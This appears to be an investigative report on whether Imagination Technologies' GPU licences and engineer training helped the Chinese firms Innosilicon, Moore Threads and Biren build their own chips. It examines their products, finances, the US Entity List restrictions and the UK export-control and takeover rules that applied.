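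This finding is the best evidence that China Reform was more than a passive investor, because it concerns a specific act and comes from judges who had heard both sides. It does not show that China Reform also ordered the licences, and documents that could settle whether it did may never have existed. When the tribunal looked for a record of bonus discussions in 2019, it noted that Imagination's board worked informally and kept no minutes.

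UK-China Transparency, which published the main allegations about the licences, asked the tribunal for documents from Black's case. It had planned to use evidence from the case in a second part of its investigation, according to Tom's Hardware. The tribunal refused, and in May 2026 it declined to reconsider. The judge explained in Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited Others 3307544.2020 Reconsideration Judgment* (2026) that outsiders may see such papers to understand how a court reached its decision, but UK-China Transparency wanted them for research into the Chinese government's actions in the technology industry.

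### What Imagination sold

In a December 2024 report, UK-China Transparency alleged that Imagination began transferring "core assets" to Chinese GPU companies in 2020 through undisclosed deals. The report's source, a former Imagination employee, said each licence had three parts.

One part was the standard package that Imagination's other customers get, which does not explain why its engineers designed the GPU as they did.

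Another part was direct teaching, which the former employee said only Apple had received before. The teachers included senior software architects as well as hardware architects, which would help a customer adapt the compiler and driver to altered circuits.

The remaining part was new documentation that Imagination's staff had to write for these customers. It covered the internal specifications of the design's basic features, the methods for verifying the design and how the company develops its products. Tom's Hardware notes that licensors usually keep such material secret because it helps customers become competitors, though they sometimes share it to meet compliance requirements. For instance, a carmaker's chip supplier may have to show a safety assessor how the engineers tested a design.

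The verification documents may have been the most valuable item. A customer can read source code and guess why it was written that way, and a wrong guess may do little harm if good tests catch it. Without the licensor's test methods, the customer has to work out what could go wrong in a design it did not create.

The Guardian, which published its own investigation that month, reported that each licence cost several million dollars and that the training was to last two years. Bingham told MPs in 2020 that Imagination spent more than 80% of its revenue on research and development. At that rate, its 2024 revenue of $108 million would imply research and development spending of about $86 million a year, and a licence fee of $5 million would cover about three weeks of it.

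A low price is usual for an ordinary licence, since the licensor can sell the same design many times and often collects royalties too. It is less usual for training that could turn a customer into a rival, because the licensor ought to charge for the sales it will lose. The training may have been more modest than the former employees believe, or whoever agreed the price may not have much minded losing those sales. Imagination may also have needed the cash. It was still making losses in 2020, when Bingham told MPs that only a very small part of its revenue came from Chinese chip companies.

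A customer does not need two years of training to connect a finished GPU to the rest of a chip. Training of that length would suit a customer that planned either to modify the design heavily or to replace it. A programme that began in 2020 or 2021 would normally have finished before October 2023, when the United States placed export restrictions on the customers.

### What each source was in a position to know

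According to Computing's summary, two insiders told the Guardian that the licences contained "knowledge transfer programmes" so broad that Moore Threads and Biren could almost certainly reproduce Imagination's whole technology, and that Imagination's engineers came under pressure to teach their Chinese counterparts. Both insiders had left Imagination before the training was complete, so they could know what the company had agreed to teach and how the early work went, but not whether the architects delivered the whole course or how much the customers' engineers learned.

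Their statement about reproducing the technology is therefore a prediction by people who knew the material well. The same is true of the UK-China Transparency source's fear that the company would close once the three customers had its know-how. The company shrank but did not close. An MP put its British workforce at 581 in May 2020, and Tom's Hardware gives a total staff of 520 for 2023. Job cuts of that size would fit the plan Black described, but also a loss-making company trying to save money.

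One of the Guardian's insiders may also be UK-China Transparency's source, so there may be fewer than three separate witnesses. The licence is least in doubt for Innosilicon, which has publicly acknowledged using Imagination's designs, whereas Biren and Moore Threads describe their architectures as their own. But the Guardian's insiders spoke about Biren and Moore Threads, so fewer sources support the claim that Imagination taught Innosilicon's engineers.

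Black had left Imagination by mid-April 2020 and did not witness the training. When he told MPs in 2026 that Imagination had carried out the "full transfer", he credited UK-China Transparency with finding the people who took part. The BBC also reported as fact that Imagination's technology "was transferred to China" after Black left, but it did not say which technology or who received it. An ordinary licence would fit that description.

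The denials that MPs heard in May 2020 have the opposite weakness of coming too early. Bingham said Imagination had not transferred technology to gain access to the Chinese market. Sir Hossein Yassaie, who had run the company years before, thought there had probably been no transfer "up to now". Rayfield, who was still working out his notice, saw no malicious intent "at this time", a phrase that one MP noticed he had used twice. All three may have been right that day, but a two-year training programme that started in 2020 would have had most of its lessons still to come.

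Imagination and its customers have the contracts, the new documents and the records of who taught what. These records would resolve most of the open questions about what the programme contained, but they would not show how much anyone learned.

### Imagination's replies

Imagination confirms that it sold the licences and that they came with training, but it disputes how the allegations characterise this. The table sets the allegations beside Imagination's statements to UK-China Transparency and the press.

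| Allegation | Imagination's reply |
|---|---|
| The deals were unusual. | Architectural licences are "entirely normal" in the industry and at Imagination. The package varies with the customer and the intended product. |
| Senior architects taught customers how the designs work and why. | Customers need training to design chips with the technology and, where relevant, to customise it "for their permitted use only". |
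| The teaching was broad enough for customers to reproduce the whole technology. | The arrangements were limited in scope, duration and use. Sharing all of the company's knowledge would make no strategic sense. |
| Imagination transferred core assets to Chinese companies. | It transferred neither its assets nor its proprietary know-how. It supplied packages of technology with a licence to use them. |
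| The owners wanted to put the technology at the Chinese state's disposal. | Neither Imagination nor its owners ever considered or made a deal with the aim of enabling state or military use. |

Imagination's reply that the arrangement was normal is true of architectural licences, which other companies also sell. But the former employee's complaint was about the teaching and the specially written documents. If Imagination had taught only one customer in that way before, the training could be exceptional even if the licence was normal. Imagination could rebut this by naming other customers that received the same lessons, or by saying how many there were if their names are confidential.

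Imagination's denial that it passed on proprietary know-how is difficult to take literally, because an engineer who shows a customer how to customise a GPU is passing on know-how that belongs to the engineer's employer. Imagination presumably means that it taught customers only what they needed for the designs they had licensed. That would be a reasonable defence, and the limits on scope would support it if they were tight. But a limit to one GPU design is not very tight, because much of what an engineer learns about verifying one GPU will apply to the next.

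The argument from strategy is stronger than it may look, because a company that earns its money from licensing would be foolish to train its own replacements. Bingham also told MPs that Canyon Bridge aimed to sell Imagination for more than it had paid. An owner with that aim should want to protect the know-how, which was most of what it had bought. The argument fails only if someone with influence over the company cared more about Chinese chip-making than about the value of the investment. UK-China Transparency believes that China Reform did, because China Reform's job is to support China's strategic industries. The tribunal's finding about the dismissal shows that China Reform could put pressure on the board, but the only evidence that it asked for a transfer of knowledge is Black's account of the teahouse.

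Another, more ordinary possibility is that a managing director with losses to cover sells training that will hurt the company in five years because it needs the fee this year. During the 2020 hearing, an MP cited a European Chamber of Commerce survey in which over 20% of businesses said they felt compelled to transfer technology to stay in the Chinese market. Bingham said Imagination had not felt compelled. But many companies without a Chinese owner evidently have, so one cannot tell from the licences alone who wanted them.

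Imagination worded its last reply carefully. Computing rightly italicised "with the aim of" when it quoted the statement, because a seller can have no military aim and still supply a customer that has one. The reply is also compatible with Black's story, because he described a request to move knowledge to Chinese engineers and did not say that China Reform mentioned weapons. Imagination separately told the BBC that its technology is not used in military products and that it has always complied with export laws.

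Imagination probably taught at least two of these customers much more than a standard licensee learns. Former employees describe the programme in some detail, and the company admits to providing training for customisation. It is much less certain that the customers learned to build the whole design themselves, because nobody who has spoken publicly saw the end of the programme.

### Falling sales and the search for a buyer

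Despite the licences, Imagination's revenue fell by 39.7% in 2025, to $65.1 million, according to Telecompaper's *Imagination Technologies revenue hit by end of long-term contract*. Licensing revenue dropped by $44.5 million while royalties rose by $1.6 million. The company blamed the end of a long-term customer contract, lower royalties from carmakers' chips and a weak economy.

Telecompaper does not name the lost customer. It was probably not one of the three Chinese companies, because their reported fees were far too small to explain the shortfall. Apple's 2020 agreement would be about the right size.

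By October 2026 Imagination was in trouble with its lenders because it had lacked the cash to meet a loan condition requiring it to keep a minimum amount available (Ingham, 2026, *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future*). "Material uncertainty" is the accountants' term for serious doubt about whether a business can carry on. The company also reported that trading had since improved.

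Canyon Bridge had put Imagination up for sale by the time Tom's Hardware published *UK chipmaker Imagination Technologies up for sale*, a few months after the UK-China Transparency report. In 2026 Imagination appointed a new chief executive, Markus Mosen, and the end of Black's case removed a large potential debt. Harold, in *A new CEO, a cleared deck*, wondered why nobody had bought Imagination yet, given how few companies have GPU designs to sell. Price may be one reason. To recover the £550 million it paid, Canyon Bridge would need a buyer willing to spend more than ten times Imagination's 2025 revenue.

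## What the three Chinese companies could build afterwards

The Guardian's two insiders predicted that Moore Threads and Biren would be able to reproduce all of Imagination's technology. Both companies and Innosilicon have since sold chips, which offer some test of that prediction. But a chip that works well does not show how its makers learned to design it. It might contain Imagination's code, new circuits by engineers who attended Imagination's lessons, or the work of people who had learned chip design at Nvidia years earlier.

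### Innosilicon's graphics cards

Innosilicon's case is the easiest to trace because the company named its supplier. It already sold circuits that connect processors to memory and to other chips. In 2020 it announced a graphics card built around Imagination's BXT, a GPU design that customers can scale up by putting several copies on one chip. The Fantasy One card followed in 2021. Its successor, Fantasy II, also used an Imagination GPU.

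These cards show that Innosilicon could use a licensed GPU, which takes much less expertise than replicating one. Imagination had designed the GPU and the method for joining copies of it. Innosilicon supplied the memory connections and the rest of the card, which is difficult work, but the company knew how to do it before it took the licence.

Peddie estimated in *Imagination's Chinese partners now running DeepSeek* that Fantasy II runs AI programs at about 40 trillion operations per second (TOPS), and likened it to Nvidia's RTX 3070, a gaming card from 2020. The comparison is generous, since Nvidia rates the 3070 at about 160 TOPS for calculations on 8-bit numbers.

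In September 2025 Innosilicon presented a third card, Fenghua 3, and described it as its own design based on the open RISC-V instruction set. The use of RISC-V does not show who designed the card's graphics hardware. RISC-V's creators meant it for general-purpose processors, and it does not include the hardware that turns triangles into pixels. Innosilicon must have designed that hardware, bought it or kept it from the earlier cards. If the card is its own design, Innosilicon went from acknowledged licensee to independent designer in about five years, which is what Imagination's critics fear.

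### Moore Threads' four generations

Zhang Jianzhong, who had run Nvidia's business in China, founded Moore Threads in June 2020. Chen and Li (2025), in the stockbroker's weekly note *电子行业周报*, report that the company then released a new GPU architecture every year: Sudi in 2021, Chunxiao in 2022, Quyuan in 2023 and Pinghu in 2024.

Moore Threads' early products included the S80, a gaming card, and the S3000, which serves desktops to users over a network. In the prospectus for its share sale, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the company says it developed the later Pinghu to train and run AI models with trillions of parameters. By mid-2025 it was working on fifth and sixth generations for AI, and on Lushan, a graphics chip it hoped would be two to three times as fast as the S80.

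The prospectus makes these chips hard to compare with Nvidia's. Moore Threads reports that its software reaches 98% of the hardware's theoretical speed when multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. A slow chip can also reach 98% of its limit, and the company does not give the theoretical speed. It says only that a single chip reaches "a certain level".

The first generation is the best circumstantial evidence of a licence. Moore Threads had at most 19 months between its founding and the end of 2021 to hire a team, design and verify a GPU, have it manufactured and write a driver. Apple, with far more money and an existing chip team, seems to have replaced Imagination's GPU one part at a time. A start-up that released a complete GPU so quickly very probably began with someone else's design.

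Whether the design was Imagination's is less certain. Imagination has confirmed that it sold the licence, but this does not establish which products the customer used it in. Peddie wrote only that "we believe" Moore Threads works with Imagination, and noted that Imagination was reluctant to name all its Chinese customers.

### What Moore Threads told its investors

Under the heading of technical cooperation, Moore Threads states that it developed all the core technology of its "latest products" itself, which does not rule out licensed technology in earlier products. But two pages later, the company states that all its core technologies come from its own research, without limiting the claim to its latest products.

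Both statements can be true if Moore Threads does not count licensed circuits as core technology. The company lists its core technologies, including graphics rendering, the graphics driver, AI acceleration and links between chips, and describes all of them as its own work except its AI training software, which adapts an open-source framework. A company could call its rendering architecture self-developed after heavily altering a licensed one, and investors would have no easy way to check.

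Moore Threads still depended on at least some licensed technology at the end of 2024. Its lawyers, Jingtian & Gongcheng, reviewed its major contracts then in force, including technology licence agreements, for their legal opinion on its share sale, *关于摩尔线程智能科技（北京）股份有限公司首次公开发行人民币普通股股票并在科创板上市的法律意见书*. The opinion does not name the licensors and refers readers to a separate report for details. The licensors might include Imagination, but GPU companies also license memory controllers, general-purpose processor cores and much else.

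Moore Threads' audited accounts, *已审财务报表* (2025), show that its intangible assets fell from 139 million yuan at the end of 2022 to 63 million in mid-2025. A company would normally record a long licence it had bought as an intangible asset. The 2022 figure, about $20 million, is large enough to include a licence at the reported price of several million dollars. The decline suggests that Moore Threads was using up old purchases faster than it made new ones. But intangible assets can also include design software, and a company may instead record a licence as a research expense, so this is weak evidence either way.

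The company also reported 468 invention patents by mid-2025, up from 402 six months earlier. These show that its engineers were inventing things, but other parts of the chip could still have come from a licensed design, because a company can patent its improvements to one.

### Engineers and research spending

Moore Threads did not rely on Imagination for basic knowledge of GPUs. It says that most of its core research staff have more than 15 years' experience with GPUs. The company was five years old when it said this, so they must have gained at least ten of those years elsewhere. Its chief technology officer, Zhang Yubo, defined the instruction set and the overall architecture.

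The company also spent heavily. The figures below come from its prospectus, its accounts and Moore Threads' *2025年年度报告* (2026), the annual report for 2025.

| Year | Revenue, million yuan | Research spending, million yuan | Research staff at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 46 | 1,116 | 871 |
| 2023 | 124 | 1,334 | 897 |
| 2024 | 438 | 1,359 | 886 |
| 2025 | 1,506 | 1,305 | 873 (in June) |

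In 2024 the company spent about $190 million on research, more than twice the roughly $86 million Imagination probably spent. By the end of 2022 it had more research staff than Imagination had employees of any kind in 2023. Its research spending over the four years totalled 5.1 billion yuan, or about $700 million. A $5 million licence would be less than 1% of that.

Price is a poor measure of value here, because a few million dollars' worth of good advice could save a large team a year of mistakes. But the spending makes it unlikely that Moore Threads simply received a finished technology from Imagination. It had staff who could use the lessons, and it would probably have learned to design GPUs without that help, though more slowly.

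Much of Moore Threads' later work also lies outside Imagination's main business. Imagination sells GPU designs mostly for phones, other small devices and cars. Moore Threads says it can link 10,000 GPUs into one system for training AI models, and that it was early among Chinese companies in supporting training with 8-bit numbers. Imagination's architects could explain how to verify a complicated GPU, which would help with any of these chips, but they were less well placed to teach a customer how to run 10,000 of them together efficiently.

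The Chinese state paid for some of the research. Moore Threads led a project on Chinese-made GPUs for Beijing's science commission from 2021, and in 2024 began projects for two national ministries.

### Biren's AI chips

Zhang Wen, a former president of the face-recognition company SenseTime, founded Biren in 2019. His co-founder Jiao Guofang had worked at Qualcomm, which designs its own GPUs, and at Huawei, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*. Biren also recruited senior people from AMD.

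In 2022, three years after it was founded, Biren presented its first products. They included the BR100, which Biren claimed could match the H100, then Nvidia's newest AI processor. The BR100 was among the first chips to combine several pieces of silicon in one package and to use the PCIe 5.0 connection, according to Pandaily's *Biren Technology Secures CSRC Filing for Hong Kong IPO*.

The type of chip Biren made makes it less likely that the company simply reused an Imagination GPU. Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026) describes Biren's first product as a general-purpose GPU. CITIC Securities' *关于摩尔线程智能科技（北京）股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之发行保荐书* (2025), the sponsor's letter for Moore Threads' share sale, explains that such chips keep the GPU's ability to do many calculations at once but leave out graphics and display functions. A large part of an Imagination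 GPU would therefore have been useless to Biren.

Biren published a block diagram of its BR100 chip at the Hot Chips conference in August 2022. Each of the chip's execution units pairs ordinary arithmetic circuits with a dedicated circuit for multiplying matrices, an arrangement similar to that in Nvidia's AI chips. Imagination's GPUs of 2020 had no dedicated matrix circuit, so Biren's engineers must have designed theirs themselves or got it from someone else. The diagram does not rule out that smaller parts, such as the circuits that schedule work, came from Imagination.

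The dates also limit what the training could have contributed. Foundries take months to make a complicated chip, so Biren must have fixed most of the BR100's design by 2021 or early 2022. A two-year programme that began in 2020 would have overlapped with the design work and might have helped a good deal with verification, but it could hardly have taught Biren's engineers how to design chips before they started on the BR100.

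Biren also had money of its own, having raised more than $654 million in 18 months from 2021, according to Pandaily. For its Hong Kong listing, it offered 247.7 million shares at up to HK$19.60 each. Yicai Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Seeks Up to USD630 Million* reports that the company planned to spend 85% of the proceeds on research, which would be about HK$4 billion at the top price. The shares began trading on 2 January 2026 and rose 76%, according to Fortune's headline.

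Moore Threads had listed in Shanghai four weeks earlier, selling 70 million shares at 114.28 yuan to raise 8 billion yuan. The Standard reports that the shares rose more than 400% on the first day. Such prices show how much investors wanted a Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but they are not evidence of where the designs came from or whether the chips are good.

### How to tell a licence from a hire

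An outsider could look for Imagination's circuits in a graphics card with a fairly simple experiment. Imagination's GPUs traditionally divide the screen into small tiles and work out which surface is visible at each point before calculating any colours. A test program could cover the whole screen with 100 opaque layers, drawing the farthest first. A conventional GPU would calculate colours for nearly every layer, because each one is in front of everything drawn so far, while an Imagination GPU would calculate them only for the nearest. If adding layers barely increases the number of colour calculations, the card probably uses Imagination's method.

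Another company could have adopted the same method independently, so the driver would also be worth examining. A company that starts with Imagination's hardware usually starts with its driver too, and the format of the commands the driver sends to the chip is awkward to change. Shared bugs would be stronger evidence. Independent teams seldom make the same obscure mistake in the same place, so a chip that reproduced several of Imagination's known bugs would very likely contain its code.

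None of these tests would detect what engineers learned from Imagination. An engineer who learned there how to test a cache may later design a completely different one, and nothing in the chip will show where the engineer was taught. Only internal records could show the influence. A dated history of the source code would show when the company replaced each licensed block and which engineers did it. Investigators could then check whether those engineers had attended the training or had come from Nvidia with the relevant experience. Test plans that closely followed Imagination's documents would also suggest its influence.

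Royalty payments could help show when a company stopped relying on Imagination's technology. If a customer tells Imagination that it owes no royalties on its newer chips, it is claiming that they no longer contain licensed technology, and Imagination has a financial reason to check. Imagination's chief revenue officer, Jake Kochnowicz, told Peddie that the business was still fairly evenly split between the United States, China and everywhere else. Chinese customers as a group evidently still needed Imagination, but the remark does not show whether the three GPU companies were still paying.

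MetaX, another Chinese GPU company, provides a rough comparison. Former AMD engineers founded it in 2020, and it listed in Shanghai in the same month as Moore Threads. It is not among the alleged recipients of Imagination's training, but it also sells AI GPUs. Experienced engineers and plenty of capital may therefore have been enough to develop them. However, MetaX could have bought help elsewhere, and nobody can test how Moore Threads' first two years would have gone without the licence.

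The insiders' prediction was about all of Imagination's technology, which includes a complete graphics GPU with its compiler and driver. Biren has not tried to sell such a GPU, so its products are not evidence for or against the prediction. Moore Threads has, and it is the most likely of the three to have replicated a complete GPU. It probably used licensed circuits at first and replaced them over several generations. But it is much harder to argue that the training made this possible, because Moore Threads employed so many experienced engineers.

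### The Entity List additions of October 2023

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Biren, Moore Threads and their affiliates to the Entity List, which bars organisations from receiving controlled items without a licence. The department said it was doing so because they were developing advanced chips whose AI capabilities could help with weapons and high-tech surveillance. It also said it would presume against granting licences.

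The reason concerned what the chips could do, so the government did not have to prove that any army had bought one. The Moore Threads prospectus does list a military–civil fusion fund among the backers of a small shareholder. The fund contributed 10% of that shareholder's capital, and the shareholder owned 0.67% of Moore Threads. The fund's indirect stake was therefore under 0.07%, which is too small to suggest military control or use.

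The 13 organisations that the department listed that day all belonged to the Biren and Moore Threads groups or had ties to them. Innosilicon was not among them, although some accounts of the Imagination licences treat all three customers as having been listed then. The department adds names several times a year, so Innosilicon's status could change, and a supplier would need to check the current list before each deal.

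CITIC Securities warned investors that the listing restricted Moore Threads' purchases of American materials and its use of design tools and licensed designs that contain American technology. Imagination, a British licensor, may need American permission to send a listed customer an update if the update contains enough controlled American technology or was made with certain American tools. But the listing probably came too late to affect the original training.

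### Why the foundry still matters

A government cannot take back what engineers have learned, but the three Chinese companies still need a foundry for every batch of GPUs because none has its own factory to make them. Moore Threads says it designs and sells its GPUs and outsources manufacturing, packaging and testing.

Changing foundry is slow and expensive. The source design can mostly stay the same, but engineers must redo the layout for the new process and check that signals still arrive in time, and the company must pay for new masks. If the new process is less advanced, the same source design will produce a larger, slower or hotter chip.

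The United States can control foundries in other countries because they use American equipment and software. Under its foreign direct product rules, a chip made abroad with such tools may need an American licence. The October 2023 listings applied these rules to Biren and Moore Threads, so a foundry anywhere needed permission before sending them chips. According to The Standard, the listing prevented Biren from using Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading foundry. TSMC had reportedly suspended work for Biren a year earlier, when the United States first restricted powerful AI chips.

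Those restrictions depend on the chip as well as the customer. Under the version of October 2023, officials multiply a chip's speed in TOPS by the number of bits in each number it processes. A score of 4,800 is enough to make it a controlled chip, and some compact chips qualify from 1,600. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840.

If the BR100 really matched the H100, it was more than three times over the limit. Peddie's estimate for Innosilicon's Fantasy II, if it refers to 8-bit numbers, gives a score of only 40 × 8 = 320. The rule could therefore prevent any foundry from freely making one customer's chips without affecting the graphics card of another customer of the same British licensor.

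A foundry does not necessarily know what a chip is for or who will receive it. In 2024 investigators found that silicon TSMC had made for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, matched parts of an AI processor from Huawei, which was already on the Entity List. In January 2025 the Commerce Department therefore told foundries to presume that any chip made with a process of 16 nanometres or finer is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer has official approval, or if a trusted company confirms that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This shifts the burden of proof to the customer, which is appropriate because the customer has an incentive to be vague about the chip.

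The rules have made supply harder for the two listed companies but have not stopped it. Biren now emphasises Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO*. It also sells software, launched in September 2024, that lets customers train one AI model on a mix of chips. This is useful in China, where few buyers can get enough of any one kind.

Moore Threads' accounts show the pressure more directly. Its advance payments to suppliers rose from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 1,135 million in mid-2025, which CITIC Securities attributed to growth and the need to order early in a changed environment. In 2024, the first full year after the listing, the company paid 1,018 million yuan for goods and services, up from 285 million in 2023. It must have found willing suppliers, though the totals do not show which foundry made its chips.

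The listing also did not stop Moore Threads' sales from growing. Revenue more than tripled in 2025, to 1.5 billion yuan, and rose 155% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, according to results published by China Securities Journal (2026). The company made a small profit that quarter, but only because of 70 million yuan in government subsidies and some other one-off gains.

Chinese foundries are the obvious way round the American rules, but they face export controls too. SMIC, the most advanced of them, has had to work without the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest circuits, because the Dutch government would not license their export. It can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but the process needs more steps and tends to waste more silicon. Chinese AI chip designers also compete with Huawei for limited foundry capacity. Biren and Moore Threads may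 now be limited more by the supply of good silicon than by their knowledge of GPU design.

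## Contract terms and British law as controls on design licences

Imagination says its contracts ban military use of its designs. Its agreements with Moore Threads, Biren and Innosilicon are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how they define military use or what Imagination may do if a customer breaks the ban. British law offered two other possible checks, export control and investment screening. There is no public record that either affected the licences, although both are stronger now than in 2020.

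### What a ban on military use can achieve

A ban of this kind usually begins with a permitted-use clause, which lists the products or markets where the customer may use the design. A customer that goes outside the list breaks its contract and probably also infringes copyright, because its permission to copy the code does not cover that use. The clause works best when the forbidden product is easy to recognise. A licence for car dashboards plainly excludes phones, but the same graphics card can go into a school's computer or an army's, and its maker may sell it to a distributor and never learn where it ended up. Jon Peddie Research reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thought it hard for a company like Imagination to ensure that its technology never contributes to something like an autonomous drone.

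An onward-transfer clause forbids the customer from passing source code and documents to anyone else without the licensor's consent. It can also require the customer to include the military ban in its contracts with distributors. It cannot sensibly forbid the sale of finished chips, since the customer paid for the right to sell them.

Licensors commonly have a right to audit a customer's sales records, because royalties depend on the number of chips shipped. To check for military use, the auditor would also need the names of the final buyers, which the customer may not know or may not be free to give. Computing pointed to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. A Chinese company that received a demand for such support could not cite a promise to a British supplier as grounds for refusing, and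 could not tell the auditor about the demand. There is no evidence that any of the three customers has received such a demand.

IBM's dispute with the Swiss software company LzLabs shows how long a customer can hide a breach. LzLabs developed software that lets programs written for IBM's mainframes, the large computers that many banks use, run on other machines. In 2013 a British company, Winsopia, took a licence for IBM's mainframe software. IBM did not know that LzLabs owned Winsopia, or that Winsopia used the software only to help develop the rival product, according to a case summary by barristers at Brick Court Chambers. The High Court ruled in March 2025 that Winsopia had broken its licence, a finding the judge restated the following month in *IBM United Kingdom Limited v LZLabs GmbH & Ors* (O'Farrell, 2025). The licence terms enabled IBM to win, but only more than 11 years after signing,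 when the rival product already existed. Winsopia was also within easy reach of an English court, whereas a Chinese customer's engineers and records would be in China.

If Imagination discovered a breach, its strongest remedy would be to end the licence, after which the customer would normally have to return or destroy the documents. That could ruin a company whose only product contained a licensed GPU, but it would do little harm to one whose engineers had finished the training and designed their own circuits. Duties of confidence usually outlast a licence, but the licensor has to show that an engineer used a particular secret and not just general skill from the training. Some technology contracts contain a "residuals" clause, which lets engineers use whatever they remember without notes.

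Only the licensor can enforce these terms. The British government is not a party to the contracts, and a licensor that needs the fees has little reason to investigate a paying customer. The ban could have given Imagination grounds to cut off a customer caught supplying an army, but it could not have limited what the customer's engineers learned. Imagination could have limited that by teaching only the units that a customer needed to change, or by holding back its verification documents until the customer had shown where its first chips went.

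### Was a GPU design on the control list?

A British company needs the government's permission to export anything on the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), whoever the customer is. Many of the electronics entries set a performance threshold, and some cover the technology for designing a product as well as the product itself.

The thresholds in the export control list in force in 2020 were poorly suited to GPUs. The list rated computers by adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. A processor that cannot do such calculations scores zero, however fast it is at the 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that graphics and AI mostly use. Designers of phone GPUs often leave out 64-bit circuits to save space.

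Another entry, 3E002, covered technology for developing processor cores and had much lower thresholds. One was performing more than eight 16-bit multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle. A GPU with hundreds of arithmetic units would easily exceed that if the entry applied to it. But the drafters wrote the entry for microprocessors and excluded "multimedia extensions", so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it covered a graphics design.

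Imagination has not published its own classification of the designs. It has said that its products are not suited to military use, and it told the BBC that it has always obeyed export law. These statements suggest that it considered its designs to be below any threshold that would have required permission. But both would also be true if it had applied for and received export licences, and a design unsuited to military use could still exceed a threshold.

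Even when a processor is on the list, the control covers only part of the knowledge behind it. The list defines the technology "required" for a listed product as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance. Suppose the list covers GPUs above a certain speed. A British engineer would need permission to explain to a foreign customer how to build the memory system that gets a design over that speed. The engineer probably wouldn't need permission to teach the customer how to plan the tests for any large chip, because that lesson would be just as useful for a slower one, though it may do more to make the customer independent.

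In April 2024 Britain added export controls on several semiconductor technologies, including GPUs and other processors, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Expands Export Controls to Semiconductor and Other Emerging Technologies*. In a notice reproduced as Chamber International's *NTE 2025/06* (2025), officials described the relevant entry as aimed at high-end chips "most suitable for AI training". They adjusted its technical limits in 2025 (*NTE 2025/13*, 2025). The entry applies to exports to any country. A British company would now probably need permission to help design a processor as fast as Biren claimed the BR100 was, but a GPU for a phone or car dashboard would probably not be controlled. The entry came too late to cover a two-year training programme that started around 2021.

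### Files, calls and lessons

Export law covers electronic and spoken transfers as well as physical goods. The European dual-use regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, treated emailing a technical document to a foreign customer, or reading one aloud over the telephone, as an export. It also counted training and working knowledge as forms of technology. If Imagination's designs were on the control list, the company therefore needed permission for its remote lessons as well as its files. If they were not, it needed permission only if an end-use control applied.

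The Export Control Joint Unit, the government body that handles export licences, says in *Military end-use controls* that export controls generally do not apply to activity wholly inside the United Kingdom. A foreign engineer could therefore attend a course at Imagination's headquarters without any export taking place, but the controls could apply if the engineer emailed or took the course notes home.

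For unlisted technology, Britain's control on technical assistance mainly concerns weapons of mass destruction. The US Commerce Department mentioned such weapons when it added Moore Threads and Biren to its Entity List in 2023, and British officials could in theory have used the same reasoning to restrict Imagination's teaching. But they would have had to rely on a very indirect link, from lessons about a GPU to a chip, an AI system, an unidentified user and finally a weapons programme.

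### The military end-use control and China

In 2020 Britain also had a military end-use control, which could cover technology not on any control list. It applied to countries under certain kinds of arms embargo, but not to China, on which Britain had long had a partial arms embargo. In a December 2021 statement to UK Parliament, ministers acknowledged "anomalies and inconsistencies" in the export control regime and promised to add China. The change took effect on 19 May 2022 through *The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022).

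The same order widened the control. Previously it had concerned items for use in weapons or in making them. It now also covers unlisted items for a country's armed forces, police or security services, and for anyone who develops or produces such items on their behalf. What an exporter to China must do depends on what it knows:

| What the exporter knows | What it must do |
|---|---|
| The item is or may be for a weapon on the military list, or for equipment to develop, make or maintain one | Contact the Export Control Joint Unit, which advises whether it needs a licence |
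| The item may be for the armed forces, police or security services, or for someone working for them, but not for a listed weapon | Nothing compulsory, though the unit recommends asking for advice and considering an application |
| The government has told it in writing that the control applies | Obtain a licence; exporting without one is a crime |

For a chip licence, the middle row matters most. A GPU company that does some work for a Chinese police force is far from building a listed weapon, so its British supplier has no duty to report the deal. The government intended this. Officials stated in *NTE 2021/14* (2021) that the wider control would apply only when the government informed the exporter, which spares companies from guessing about every customer. But officials must then learn of the deal some other way, usually when a company applies for a licence or customs officers detain a shipment,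 and source code sent over the internet does not go through customs.

The order exempts technology that is generally available to the public, which covers products that anyone can buy at retail and install "without further substantial support by the supplier". A design licence with training would not qualify, because two years of lessons from senior architects is substantial support.

The control could not have stopped Imagination from signing the licences if it signed them all before May 2022, as seems almost certain. It might have shortened the training. A two-year programme would have had about seven months left when the order took effect if it began in January 2021, and about 18 months if it began in December 2021. Officials would first have had to learn about the lessons, conclude that a customer was working for the Chinese armed forces or police, and judge that the transfer could cause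 a serious harm such as internal repression or a threat to national security.

British officials would have had the most difficulty finding evidence about the customer. American officials could list Biren and Moore Threads based on the companies' own technical claims, but the British control depends on whom the customer works for. A start-up that sells graphics cards to any buyer may have soldiers among its users without developing anything on the army's behalf. But the unit's guidance gives a wider example, of a university laboratory whose equipment is also available to teams doing military research, so officials might have treated a GPU company with one military project the same way.

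### The 2017 takeover

British ministers could have reduced the risk much earlier by stopping Canyon Bridge from buying Imagination. The two companies announced their agreement in September 2017, shortly after President Trump blocked Canyon Bridge's bid for Lattice Semiconductor (Fortune, 2017). Black later told the Business and Trade Committee that when he asked about Chinese influence, the firm's main reassurance was that the British government had vetted it.

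It is unclear how thorough this vetting was. According to Peddie, Theresa May's government approved the purchase because Canyon Bridge was licensed and regulated under American law. The firm then moved its headquarters to the Cayman Islands, outside American jurisdiction. Datenna adds that Imagination's American business was kept out of the sale so that CFIUS would have no authority to block it. If both accounts are right, Britain relied on American oversight of a buyer whose deal had been arranged to avoid American review.

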